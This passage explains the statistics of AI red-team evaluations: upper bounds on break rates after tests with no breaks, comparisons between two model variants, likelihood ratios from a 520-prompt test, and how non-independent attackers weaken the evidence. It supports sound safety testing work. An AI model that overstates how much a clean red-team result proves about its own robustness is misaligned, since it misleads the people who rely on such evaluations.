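If neither variant breaks, the team can still put an upper limit on each rate. A variant with a true rate of 1% would survive 299 independent prompts less than 5% of the time, so *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives 299 as the number of prompts needed to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. It is slightly higher for a comparison, because it must hold for both rates at once. If A and B each survive 1,000 prompts, both rates are probably below 0.37%, so the difference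 is at most 0.37 points in either direction. That would rule out the 1.4-point difference in the running example, but the limit would be too loose to be useful for the two systems in Anthropic's comparison, where vulnerabilities were far rarer.

The strength of the evidence from a test with no breaks depends on the harm rates being compared. The paper compares two hypotheses about one model, that its harm rate is some figure or half that figure, using a test of 520 prompts. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a result with no breaks multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3, while a single break multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.5. When the higher rate is below about 0.13%, one break in 520 prompts is stronger evidence for the higher rate than no breaks would be for the lower one.

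These limits assume that the prompts are independent. If 3,000 prompts came from ten attackers who each kept trying one idea, the evidence is closer to ten independent attempts than to 3,000. Ten independent failures rule out only success rates above 26%.
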